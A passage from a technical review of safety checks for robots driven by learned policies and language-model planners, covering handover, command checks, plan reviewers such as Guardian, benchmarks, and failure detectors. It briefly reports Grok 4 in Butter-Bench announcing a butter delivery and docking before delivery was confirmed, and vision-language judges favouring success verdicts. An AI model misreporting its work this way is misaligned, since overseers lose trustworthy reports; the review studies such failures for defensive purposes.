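When an operator takes over from a remote policy, a full second of the policy's actions may still be queued. Unless the software deletes them, the arm may continue with the policy's plan or alternate between the policy's commands and the operator's. The operator's hand is also unlikely to be in the same position as the robot's. If it is 20 centimetres further left and the software copies absolute positions, the arm lurches left at handover. Systems can avoid this by copying only the hand's movement after the handover.

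Before an operator returns control to the policy, the system must capture a new camera image and clear all queued actions. Real-time chunking shouldn't continue the chunk that was running before the operator intervened, because the operator has since moved the arm and may have abandoned that plan for good reason.

### Checks on the connection

Many errors in this section are easy to detect before the robot moves, because the check needs to know nothing about cups or trays.

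| Error | What the check compares | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale chunk | Time of the picture and current time | Discard the chunk |
| Malformed command | Length, number format and range | Discard and request another |
| Jump between chunks or after lost tracking | Next command and the arm's present position | Hold, then realign |
| Lost connection | Time since the last valid message | Slow down and hold |

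For the first check, the robot can timestamp each picture with its own clock and have the server return the timestamp with the chunk, so the two computers' clocks don't need to agree. A reasonable age limit is the acceptable position error divided by the object's speed. With a tolerance of three centimetres, the limit is 300 milliseconds for an object moving at 0.1 metres per second and 120 milliseconds for one moving at 0.25 metres per second. In the second case, a robot connected through the slow cloud server in Agouzoul's table would reject every chunk, which is the right result because the connection is too slow for the task.

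A format check would catch output like π0's malformed tokens, but the robot can still misinterpret a correctly formatted command. *VLAgents* (Jülg, Gamal and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between VLAs and robots as fragmented, so different programs may well use different conventions. If a server sends a joint angle of 1.5 radians and the robot reads it as 1.5 degrees, the command would still pass the format check. The jump check would probably stop the motion, because the arm is unlikely to be near 1.5 degrees when the policy wants it near 86.

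When the arm would jump from one plan to another, stopping it is more reliable than limiting its speed, because a slowed arm would still move between the plans, possibly through the obstacle that both were meant to avoid. A large disagreement between plans can also be a sign that the policy is about to fail. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses inconsistent predictions to detect erratic behaviour.

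When the connection drops, the correct way to keep a robot still depends on the type of command it was receiving. An arm stays where it is if it repeats the last position command, but keeps moving if that command was a velocity. The gripper should usually keep its last command so it doesn't drop what it is holding. A humanoid also needs its balance controller to stay active.

None of these checks can tell whether an operator is trying to do the right thing. If someone in a remote control room mistakes a bottle of cleaning fluid for cooking oil and pours it into a pan, every command may be recent, correctly formatted and smooth. A VLA receives a written instruction that a second model can compare with the scene, but the operator's goal isn't written down, so software would have to infer it from the motion. Unusual motion is weak evidence of a mistake when people take over mainly in unusual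 situations. Asking the operator to state the task first would help if they then picked up the wrong bottle by accident, but if they had misread the label, it would help only if the second model could read it correctly.

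## Wrong plans and wrong tool calls by language models that direct robots

A language model that directs a robot has to write down its next step, so software can read that step before the robot moves. The model receives the request, often with a camera image, and outputs a plan in words or calls to functions that a programmer has prepared, such as `grasp(cup)`. A VLA or conventional software then turns each step into motion.

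Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for planning, and that Elon Musk has described Grok, xAI's language model, as the future planning layer for Optimus. The planner can also be a much smaller model, which answers faster. Figure's Helix uses one with seven billion parameters (Sharrock, Petersson et al., *Butter-Bench*, 2025).

### A plan for one mug

Suppose someone asks a one-armed kitchen robot to put the red mug in the cupboard and say when it has finished. A correct plan is:

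1. `open(cupboard)`
2. `grasp(red mug)`
3. `place(red mug, cupboard, shelf=2)`
4. `close(cupboard)`
5. `report("The mug is in the cupboard.")`

The model may name an object that isn't there. If it is asked to put the red mug in the cupboard and plans from the request alone, it writes `grasp(red mug)` even when the mug is in the dishwasher. The software behind `grasp` might then return an error, or it might select the closest match, such as a red candle, and have the arm put that in the cupboard.

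A tool call can name the right function but give it a wrong argument. A range check can easily reject `shelf=5` for a cupboard with three shelves, but it would accept `shelf=1` even if that shelf is full of wine glasses. A valid number can also be in the wrong unit, as with radians and degrees in the previous section.

If the model leaves out step 1, the robot pushes the mug against a closed door. If it swaps steps 1 and 2, the robot arrives at the closed cupboard with its only hand full, though a two-armed robot could carry out the same plan. `place` may also return "done" as soon as the arm has completed its movement. If the mug slipped out on the way, the model wrongly reports success because that return value is its only information.

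A conventional program can catch some of these errors by keeping a list of facts about the scene. Each function has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the list. If s is the list before step a, the program allows the step only if

conditions(a) ⊆ s,

and then updates the list to

s′ = (s \ removed(a)) ∪ added(a).

Here, `place` requires both "mug in hand" and "cupboard open", and only `open` adds the second fact. A plan without step 1 therefore fails the check at the original step 3, while the robot is still at the table. But the check works only if the starting list of facts matches the scene.

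### Guardian: a reviewer trained on damaged plans

A vision-language model can compare the plan with the scene directly. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained one for this at Inria, the French computer science institute, and the École normale supérieure in Paris. Their check is a function

V(I, T, P) → B,

where I is the first image from the front camera, T the task, P the list of steps, and B is 1 for a correct plan and 0 for a faulty one. The check runs before the robot starts. (Guardian also compares images from before and after each step, which is a form of failure detection.)

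Training such a model requires many faulty plans, but robot datasets consist mostly of successes. The team therefore took correct plans from successful demonstrations and automatically introduced five types of error into them. The last column of the table gives the share of each type that Guardian caught across four test sets.

| Error | Example with the mug | How the team produced it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
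| Contradictory steps | Open the cupboard, then close it before placing the mug | A rule inserts a step | 100% |
| Wrong place or state | Put the mug in the oven | A language model changes one target | 90% |
| Wrong order | Place the mug, then open the cupboard | A rule swaps steps | 88% |
| Missing step | Never open the cupboard | A rule deletes a step | 86% |
| Wrong object | Grasp the blue mug | A language model replaces one object | 63% |

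Guardian's training set contains 10,688 planning examples, slightly over half from a simulator and the rest from recordings of a real robot. A larger model was given the right answer and the objects' positions for each example and wrote a short explanation. Guardian learned to produce such an explanation before its verdict, and doing so takes 4.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU. A version that was trained on the explanations but gives only the verdict takes 0.68 seconds, and its accuracy on plans is 83% instead of 84%. That version looks like the better choice for a robot that has to answer quickly.

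Guardian was right 85% of the time on new simulated tasks and 88% of the time on new tasks from the real-robot recordings. Both figures average its accuracy at checking plans and at checking completed steps. Before this training, the same model scored 65% and 69%.

Two further tests used real robots that were absent from the training data. In the first, UR5-Fail, Guardian judged 89% of 140 plans correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o managed 85% without any special training. In the second, RoboFail, Guardian scored 70% and GPT-4o 67%. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so Guardian's lead is a single plan, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52 to 83%. RoboFail is still the more independent test, because other researchers assembled it by hand. Pacaud and colleagues' own generator produced the faulty plans in UR5-Fail, so the 89% mainly shows that Guardian recognises the same kinds of faults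 in a new setting.

None of the five errors involves an absent object. When the language model swapped one object for another, it chose the replacement from a list of visible objects. Guardian's catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle requests without a valid target, like those in *Spa-Bench*.

Guardian accepts 92% of correct plans and rejects 85% of faulty ones on a test set where half the plans are faulty, which is probably far more than a good planner would produce. If 100 of a planner's 1,000 plans were faulty, Guardian would stop 85 of them and let 15 through. It would also stop 72 of the 900 good plans, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. That works well if an alarm only triggers a new plan, but it would be irritating if each alarm called a person.

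The team also tested Guardian on a real robot arm, with a language model planning the steps and separate policies carrying them out. After an alarm, the system passed Guardian's explanation back to the planner or repeated the step, up to three times. In 60 normal trials, successes rose from 34 to 44. In another 60, people moved objects or swapped them for wrong ones while the robot was working, and successes rose from 9 to 38. Most of this second gain can't have come from the plan check, because the disturbances came after the first image.

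### Butter-Bench: one function call at a time

Guardian's plan check needs a complete plan. Many language models instead choose one function call at a time, using each result to choose the next, so a check can inspect only the next call. In October 2025, Andon Labs tested six models that worked this way on a real TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot's own software planned paths and avoided obstacles, and the model called functions such as `drive`, `navigate_to`, `take_photo`, `wait` and `dock`.

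Andon Labs tested the models on delivering butter and on five parts of that job, with five runs per model and task. For comparison, three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand controlled the robot through a web page with the same functions.

| Task | Successful runs, all six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 13 of 30 | 100% |
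| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of up to 4 metres | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 8 of 30 | 100% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs (40%), one more than Claude Opus 4.1. People averaged 95%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned to reason about physical scenes, succeeded in 8, so the tuning did not help here.

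In one run of the waiting task, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and called `dock` six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter. It reported a delivery that, based on the information available to it, had not happened. A rule could have blocked the `dock` call until a scale under the tray showed the butter was gone.

In the kitchen task, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because its failed attempts had moved the robot around a corner and within range. In another task, the same model turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view of a paper bag, overcorrected, and gave up with "I'm lost!"

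The most dangerous errors involved stairs. Models tried to drive the robot down them until the team added to the instructions that it had wheels. Later, a model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the staff, misjudged the movement and drove the robot off the edge. A check of the plan's meaning would probably have approved it, because the plan itself was sensible. A downward-facing distance sensor that stops the wheels at an edge would address the error more directly.

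These are 2025 models, and five runs per task is a small sample. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The work was done for Anthropic, which develops several of the models. The language model chose speed and direction, and a separate policy moved the legs. No model managed a complete loop of the office corridors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small trash can but judged it to be out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the image. The robot caught a leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward a table that was only a reflection in a glass door, and someone had to stop the robot. Some older models described the robot as getting closer to the table while it was walking away. The paper gives no counts for these errors. In simulation, telling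 the models which way the robot was facing improved results in every set-up tested, which suggests that losing track of position is a large part of the problem.

Writing a whole program in advance avoids some of these errors. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote software for the same kind of robot, and a person approved its commands. It completed five jobs, such as reading the camera and detecting a beach ball, in about 12 minutes on average. A team of people with an older Claude model had needed 264 minutes. But the program failed to bring the ball back, because it got behind the ball and then controlled its pushes poorly. Reviewing the code before running it could hardly have prevented this, since the ball's path depends on each push.

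### Plans that work and do harm

Suppose a person asks the kitchen robot to move a pan from the stove to a low table, and the plan is `grasp(pan)`, then `place(pan, low table)`. Both objects exist, the steps are in order, and the robot can carry them out. If the pan is hot and a small child is standing at the table, the plan is dangerous but still correct by Guardian's definition, which concerns only whether the steps accomplish the task. A check for danger has to evaluate the plan's consequences separately.

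Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests models on such questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first version, which uses records from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals that report some 500,000 injuries a year. A language model uses these records to generate situations paired with actions that would make the injury more or less likely, including actions by a bystander.

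A language model makes the questions harder by adding one statement that reverses the right answer. For example, putting a hot pan on a low table might be acceptable in an empty kitchen but unacceptable if the description mentions a toddler beside the table. If the tested model gives the same answer to both versions, it gets one wrong, so it can't do well just by treating every hot pan as dangerous.

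The second version, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), contains written injury scenarios, images with physical constraints that the robot must obey, and videos of injuries. Google's own models generated these from hospital injury reports and a list of constraints. The reports keep the hazards realistic, but generated images and videos may make a hazard easier to see than it would be in a real kitchen, where an ordinary camera often can't show whether a pan is hot. Good answers also don't guarantee safe plans. A model may answer correctly that a toddler shouldn't be near a hot pan, yet produce a plan that doesn't account for this when the request is only to clear the stove.

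*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two models built for robots refused hazardous instructions. Each model received an instruction and a still image from a simulated scene, and had to decide whether the action was safe. Each level had five tasks, with ten trials each.

| Level | RoboBrain2.0-7B | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instruction | 80% | 56% |
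| Hazard that follows from the physics of the scene | 40% | 72% |
| Hazard hidden in an innocent-sounding instruction | 20% | 36% |

Even the better model would have allowed 32 of the 50 instructions in the last row. Cui and colleagues credit RynnBrain-CoP's higher average to its explicit reasoning, but the two models also differ in other ways. RynnBrain-CoP also did worse on the openly harmful instructions. The measure covers only hazardous requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, but a kitchen robot must also rarely refuse safe requests.

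An approval based on a still image can also go out of date. If the child arrives after the reviewer approves the plan for the pan, the check would have to run again before the robot puts the pan down. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per verdict, and a child walking at one metre per second can cover more than four metres in that time.

### When the reviewer makes the planner's mistake

A second model reduces errors only to the extent that it fails on different plans from the first. If the planner is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, faulty plans reach the robot at a rate of

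e × m.

If 10% of plans are wrong and Guardian misses an average of 15% of those, then 1.5% of all plans are wrong but pass the check. Guardian misses 37% of plans with the wrong object, and this rate could be higher in practice. A language model created the test plans by replacing the object in a correct plan, so nothing in the image caused the error. A real planner might choose the blue mug because poor light makes it look red, and a reviewer that receives the same image may then agree. In such cases, the reviewer would catch almost none of the planner's errors.

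Pacaud and colleagues had a person read Guardian's explanations for 300 verdicts from three tests, most of which concerned completed steps. Depending on the test, 68 to 93% of the wrong verdicts began with a wrong description of the image, and the rest with bad reasoning about a correct description. Guardian accepted one faulty plan after overlooking that an object was upside-down, and another after misjudging the relative heights of several items. A different language model might not do better with the same camera image. A depth camera, a second viewpoint or a barcode would give the reviewer evidence that the planner didn't have.

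A weak reviewer can also make a working robot worse. When Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian's underlying model without the special training, successes in normal trials fell from 34 to 28 of 60. The drop is small, but all three tasks got worse. Berman and colleagues found the same problem at the level of individual actions, when language models could accept, change or replace each action that a VLA proposed. On 40 familiar simulated tasks, every pairing of a language model and a VLA did worse than the VLA alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of their other tests, lost some successes by overriding good actions. It was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, where it solved a significant share.

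If the reviewer can't tell which mug the person meant, it can ask. The person's answer settles the ambiguity better than a third model would, but people don't want a question before every step. In *Butter-Bench*, Gemini ER 1.5 was instructed to ask questions only when necessary, but it asked so many that three of its five attempts at the full delivery failed.

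## Limits and failure detectors tested on the command stream

A reviewer like Guardian checks a plan written in words, so it cannot check the motor commands that the policy later sends. Many policies produce no written plan. A check on these policies has to use the commands or the calculations that produced them.

SafeContract, the software that Gupta tested, uses only the outgoing commands, so it needs no access to the model. It adds about 13 microseconds per step. Other detectors also use camera images or the policy's internal signals, and they take more work to set up. Most of the evidence on both kinds of detector comes from simulation.

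### Limits taken from demonstrations

SafeContract keeps each command within an allowed range and caps the change from one step to the next, as described in the first section. These limits are hard to choose. Gupta reports that a common hand-picked speed limit would have clipped a significant share of the expert demonstrators' actions.

Gupta therefore calculates the position limits from demonstrations by conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of normal examples into a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. The software gives each example a score for how unusual it is and sorts the scores. For n examples and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

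k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 examples and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new normal example is equally likely to rank in any of 100 places, five of which are above the threshold, so it causes a false alarm 5% of the time. This works for any distribution of scores, as long as the new example comes from the same source as the old ones. In Gupta's test, limits set at 5% covered 97.9% of the held-out demonstration data and were 25% tighter than the usual rule of thumb of four standard deviations.

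The guarantee covers only false alarms on normal data, not the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the limits will catch.

Gupta uses a simpler rule for speed, setting each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of its changes between consecutive commands in the demonstrations. The demonstrators therefore exceeded each limit in 1% of steps. On a robot with 14 joints, that comes to 14 violations in every 100 steps of expert work, so a violation doesn't indicate trouble.

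### Which motions go with a failed task

Gupta ran three small policies in simulation. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which builds its motions from a learned set of discrete codes, pushed a T-shaped block onto a target. ACT passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. Gupta calls all three VLAs, but none of them takes language instructions.

For each episode, the software calculated several measures of the motion, and Gupta tested how well each measure separated failures from successes. The yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one:

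AUROC = P(score of a failure > score of a success), with ties counted as half.

A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. AUROC has the advantage of not depending on a threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how many false alarms a robot would raise in use.

| Measure over the whole episode | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
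| Jerk (sudden changes of acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Steadiness of direction | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Speed violations barely predicted failure, because a wrong action can look physically normal. If ACT moves the gripper smoothly to a spot with no cube, every command is within the limits. Diffusion Policy's successful episodes had slightly more violations than its failures. Gupta attributes this to the successful episodes' larger and more confident movements, but a difference that small could also be chance.

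Counting direction reversals worked much better. Suppose a joint's commanded angle goes from 10 degrees to 12, 13, 12 and 14. The changes are +2, +1, −1 and +2, so the direction reverses twice in three opportunities. This rarely happens when a policy is making progress toward its goal, but it happens often when the policy switches back and forth between two motions.

Jerk depended on how the policy generated its motion. VQ-BeT jumps from one code to another, and these jumps get worse when it fails. Diffusion Policy smooths its motion as it removes noise, even when the motion makes no progress on the task. A jerk monitor that works for one policy may therefore be useless for another.

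### How far the reversal result reaches

The AUROC values come from 250 simulated episodes, so their 95% intervals are wide. The interval for ACT's reversals runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Gupta also acknowledges that real robots may behave differently.

Gupta's claim that speed violations are "non-predictive everywhere" is too strong. They scored 0.69 for VQ-BeT, and a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.79, which is clearly better than chance. Gupta also recommends steadiness of direction as a second monitor for Diffusion Policy, where it scored 0.70. The published definition of a reversal counts changes in the sign of the action, but in the pushing task the actions are positions between 0 and 512, so their sign never changes. The measure presumably uses the changes between commands, as in the example above.

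As measured, the reversal rate can't serve as a pre-execution signal, because the software computes it over an entire episode, after the task has succeeded or failed. It may also reflect what the robot does after it fails. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for VLAs, notes a related problem in LIBERO, where a run ends as soon as it succeeds but a failing run continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds would appear perfect. If Gupta's simulator also stops at success, the failed episodes include a long period in which the robot is already stuck, and many of the reversals may come from that period.

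A version for a working robot, which Gupta didn't test, would count reversals over the past few seconds and in the chunk waiting to be executed. It might catch repetition loops like those Yu and Qiu recorded on the SO-101, though only after the arm had swung back and forth a few times. Wiping and stirring would need a higher threshold because they consist of reversals.

A much larger study suggests that signals of this type are weaker on actual VLAs. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) analysed 96,000 simulated pick-up attempts by four VLAs. The best measure of unstable motion reached an AUROC of only 0.655. The paper's own method, which divides the workspace into small cubes and marks those the gripper passed through mainly in failed runs, reached 0.704. Both figures are again for complete trajectories, and the map of marked cubes did worse when applied to a different task.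 The comparison with Gupta is loose, since unstable motion can mean several things, but 0.9 looks optimistic for a VLA.

How much enforcing the limits reduces success is also uncertain. Gupta reports that SafeContract caused no statistically significant loss of success in any of the three set-ups. With ACT, success fell from 31 of 50 episodes (62%) to 28 of 50 (56%). The test Gupta used gives p = 0.68, which means only that chance could easily produce such a difference. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13. Detecting a real loss of six points reliably would take roughly 1,000 episodes with the limits and 1,000 without. Fifty episodes can't show that the limits cause no loss, but a small loss seems more likely than a large one, because the other two policies lost one and two points in 200 episodes each.

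### Speed limits and injury

A measure can be worth limiting even if it predicts task failure poorly. A speed cap reduces the force of a collision whether or not the task would have succeeded. Gupta's AUROC values do not reflect this benefit, because the simulations included no people and the study recorded no contact forces.

The two purposes call for different limits. Gupta's speed limit reflects how fast the demonstrators moved. If they worked quickly because nobody was near the robot, the limit is high, and the arm can hit someone hard without exceeding it. A limit meant to prevent injury has to be based on what a human body can tolerate, as in the contact-force standards that the BMW section covers. That limit may be well below the speed of ordinary demonstrations, and would then slow good and bad runs alike.

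Developers should therefore not treat a speed cap's activations as warnings of failure, or remove the cap if they find that its activations don't predict failure.

### Signals from inside the policy

Since wrong actions can look normal, some researchers look for signs of failure in the calculations that come before the action. *SAFE* uses the numbers in the last layer of a VLA, just before the model converts them into motion. At each decision, the software combines them into one vector e. A small network g with two layers then turns e into a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

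s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range. (Another version uses a network with memory instead of a sum.) The team trained g on successful and failed runs of several tasks. It needed to know only how each run ended, not when it went wrong. The score takes less than a millisecond to compute.

The more often a detector checks a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it checks ten times a second during an 84-second task and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it will interrupt 57% of good runs (1 − 0.999⁸⁴⁰, if the errors are independent). *SAFE* therefore applies conformal prediction to the whole curve of scores. It uses successful runs to calculate an upper boundary that changes over time. The scores of a new successful run should stay below this boundary from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

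The researchers tested *SAFE* on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the detector's average AUROC was 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. They also ran the π0-FAST-DROID policy on a real Franka arm, the combination that the Pennsylvania laboratory used. The AUROC there was 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. The real-robot data included 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so the detector couldn't score well just by recognising the difficult tasks.

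The boundary's guarantee also did not hold on new tasks, because their scores don't come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In three of the five set-ups, the false-alarm rate on successful runs exceeded α.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector trained only on successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and, at the same time, the policy is uncertain about what to do.

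FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has fixed random weights and converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, using only successful runs. It is less accurate on observations that don't resemble its training data, so a larger error indicates a less familiar scene.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many action chunks from the same observation. It sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of predictions in each bin. Suppose half the chunks take the cup to the left of a bottle and half to the right. The predictions fill two bins, and the entropy is 0.7. If they scatter evenly over 20 bins, it is 3.0. Entropy is lower in the first case, where either path would work, whereas variance could be higher because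 the two paths are far apart.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It caught 91% of the failures, on average after 30% of the maximum time, but raised an alarm in 35% of the successful runs. These results come from a threshold without the conformal guarantee. With a threshold that has the guarantee, false alarms fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of the failures and warned later, at 47% of the maximum time.

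Even these figures may overstate the method's performance. The team chose the time window's length and the threshold type by their results in the test environments, for FIPER and for its competitors. Calibration on the real tasks used just ten successful runs. With ten examples, a conformal threshold can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11 runs unless it never raises an alarm. The policies were also small and trained for a single task. On large VLAs, generating many chunks takes time. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, which would worsen the delays in the command link.

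Both detectors can compute a score before the robot executes the latest chunk, so in that narrow sense they could serve as pre-execution checks. But they estimate whether the whole run will fail. A high score doesn't show that the pending chunk is the harmful one, and withholding it may not fix the cause of the problem. In the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

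### Warnings that come in time

A warning halfway through a run can come too late, since the robot may already have dropped the pot. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore measure the time to a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. For each failed run, they restored the simulator to saved moments and let the policy try again four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest of these moments after which practically none of the retries succeed.

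The detector uses the activations of OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over the image. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites dense activations as a small number of active features, makes the signals easier to interpret. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability of failure from the average of the last 40 steps. The detector raises an alarm only after two high estimates in a row.

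| Alarm threshold | False alarms among successful runs | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Such simulations commonly run at 20 steps a second, and at that rate 70 steps last 3.5 seconds. That is enough time for software to stop an arm but rarely enough for a person to come and help. The strictest threshold misses two-thirds of the failures it could have flagged in time and still interrupts one in seven good runs.

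Before the point of no return, the detector's AUROC was 0.71. This may largely reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than anything that happens during a run. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. A detector that ignored the robot's behaviour and assigned each run the average failure rate of its task would have an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 runs, calculated from the published success rates. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.71 comes from a smaller set of held-out runs. But Rogers and colleagues compare their detector only with a baseline that takes no input, which doesn't rule out this explanation.

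Three of the five features most strongly linked to failure peaked only in the moka-pot task, where 88% of runs fail anyway, so they may indicate the task rather than the failure. Another feature is more informative. It rose in four tasks, often while the gripper was nearly motionless beside an object it hadn't managed to lift, and 29 of the 30 runs in which it was strongest failed.

*SAFE* reports a similar result in one simulated set-up, where its detector flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step. The arm had barely moved by then, so the detector can only have been responding to the scene, the instruction or the policy's initial response to them. This is still useful, because a robot that recognises a task it usually fails could decline it before moving, which would be a true check before execution. For familiar tasks, a list of past success rates might work almost as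 well, but it would not help with new ones.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found failure signals in π0.5 as well. The most informative signal was how clearly the direction of the next movement could be read from the activations, and signals about the gripper's state were weaker.

Four retries give only a coarse estimate of the point of no return, and some late retries fail because time runs out. The estimate is also specific to OpenVLA, so a person or a better policy might rescue a run after that point.

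### Judging and undoing a failed attempt

If no warning comes in time, a robot can still check the result afterward. Developers increasingly use vision-language models for this, giving them the instruction and a recording of the attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model judges correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

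The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On precise assembly, such as fitting a peg into a hole, no model exceeded 0.60. The same problem arose at the motor factory in Pohang, where a cable stuck at the edge of its hole looked almost the same as an inserted one. Four of the 14 sources include force or sound recordings that might settle such cases, but the benchmark gives the models only images and text.

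Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. Guardian, one of the specialized models, averaged 0.63. It scored 0.85 on edited recordings from its own developers' benchmark, but 0.51 on recordings of people steering robots through everyday tasks. This weakens the case for relying on Guardian's earlier results in a new workplace, at least for judging completed steps. *FailBench* doesn't test how well models check plans.

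Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one strong model, Gemma 4, and concluded that the models tended to report success in ambiguous cases. Longer reasoning did not help. Cropping the images to the decisive area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models gained about two points at three times the cost.

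The bias toward reporting success is less safe than a bias toward reporting failure. A robot that wrongly registers the tap as closed will go on to the next job, while one that wrongly registers it as open will usually check again.

*Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* describes a system that responds to a detected failure by stopping the policy, returning to an earlier safe step and applying a correction. The paper's dataset, VLA-FixBench, labels faults of perception, planning and control, and where and when to repair them. The researchers tested 20 vision-language models on it and found them still too limited for reliable recovery. When human experts supplied the diagnosis instead, success rates rose by 13% on LIBERO and 35% on real robots. Those gains are an upper bound for the method, not what the models achieved by themselves.

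Rolling back also undoes less on a real robot than in a simulator. It can return the arm to its earlier position, but it can't clean up a spill. Rolling back is still useful after a missed grasp or a misplaced object, provided the software takes a new picture before trying again.

### False alarms over a shift

The detectors in this section faced tests in which roughly half the runs failed. A robot in regular service should fail far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of attempts that fail, s the share of failures that the detector catches, and f the share of successful attempts in which it raises a false alarm, then the probability that an alarm is correct is

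ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

At BMW's target of 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 428 cycles. Suppose 1% of them fail, and a detector catches 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such a detector would be much better than any described here. It would catch nearly all of the four or so failures per shift, but it would also interrupt 21 of the 424 successful cycles, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

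The robot would stop 25 times in ten hours. Nomagic's chief scientist considers even one human intervention an hour too many in many cases, and this detector would require more than two. Staff who find nothing wrong five times out of six may also start dismissing alarms without looking, including the true ones.

The result is much worse with the rates measured in tests. FIPER's rates of 91% and 35% would produce 4 true alarms and 148 false ones per shift. The strictest threshold used by Rogers and colleagues would produce one timely warning and 59 false alarms. These estimates are rough because the rates come from other tasks and policies, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

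The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that a rate is that low takes more data than these studies collected for any single task. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 successful runs without a single false alarm.

The same detector is far more useful on a policy that often fails. At the 43% failure rate inferred for the Siemens packing robot, it would raise 41 true alarms and 3 false ones in 100 attempts. A team could find a detector very helpful during a pilot project but a nuisance once the policy has improved.

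As with Guardian's alarms, the disruption from false alarms depends largely on whether each one calls a person. If the robot instead pauses for two seconds and takes another measurement, the 21 false alarms in the BMW example add 42 seconds of delay per shift. If the second measurement is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about one of the 21 false alarms remains, along with nearly all the true ones. That independence is doubtful if both measurements rely on the same images, so a scale or a force sensor is a better choice for the second measurement.

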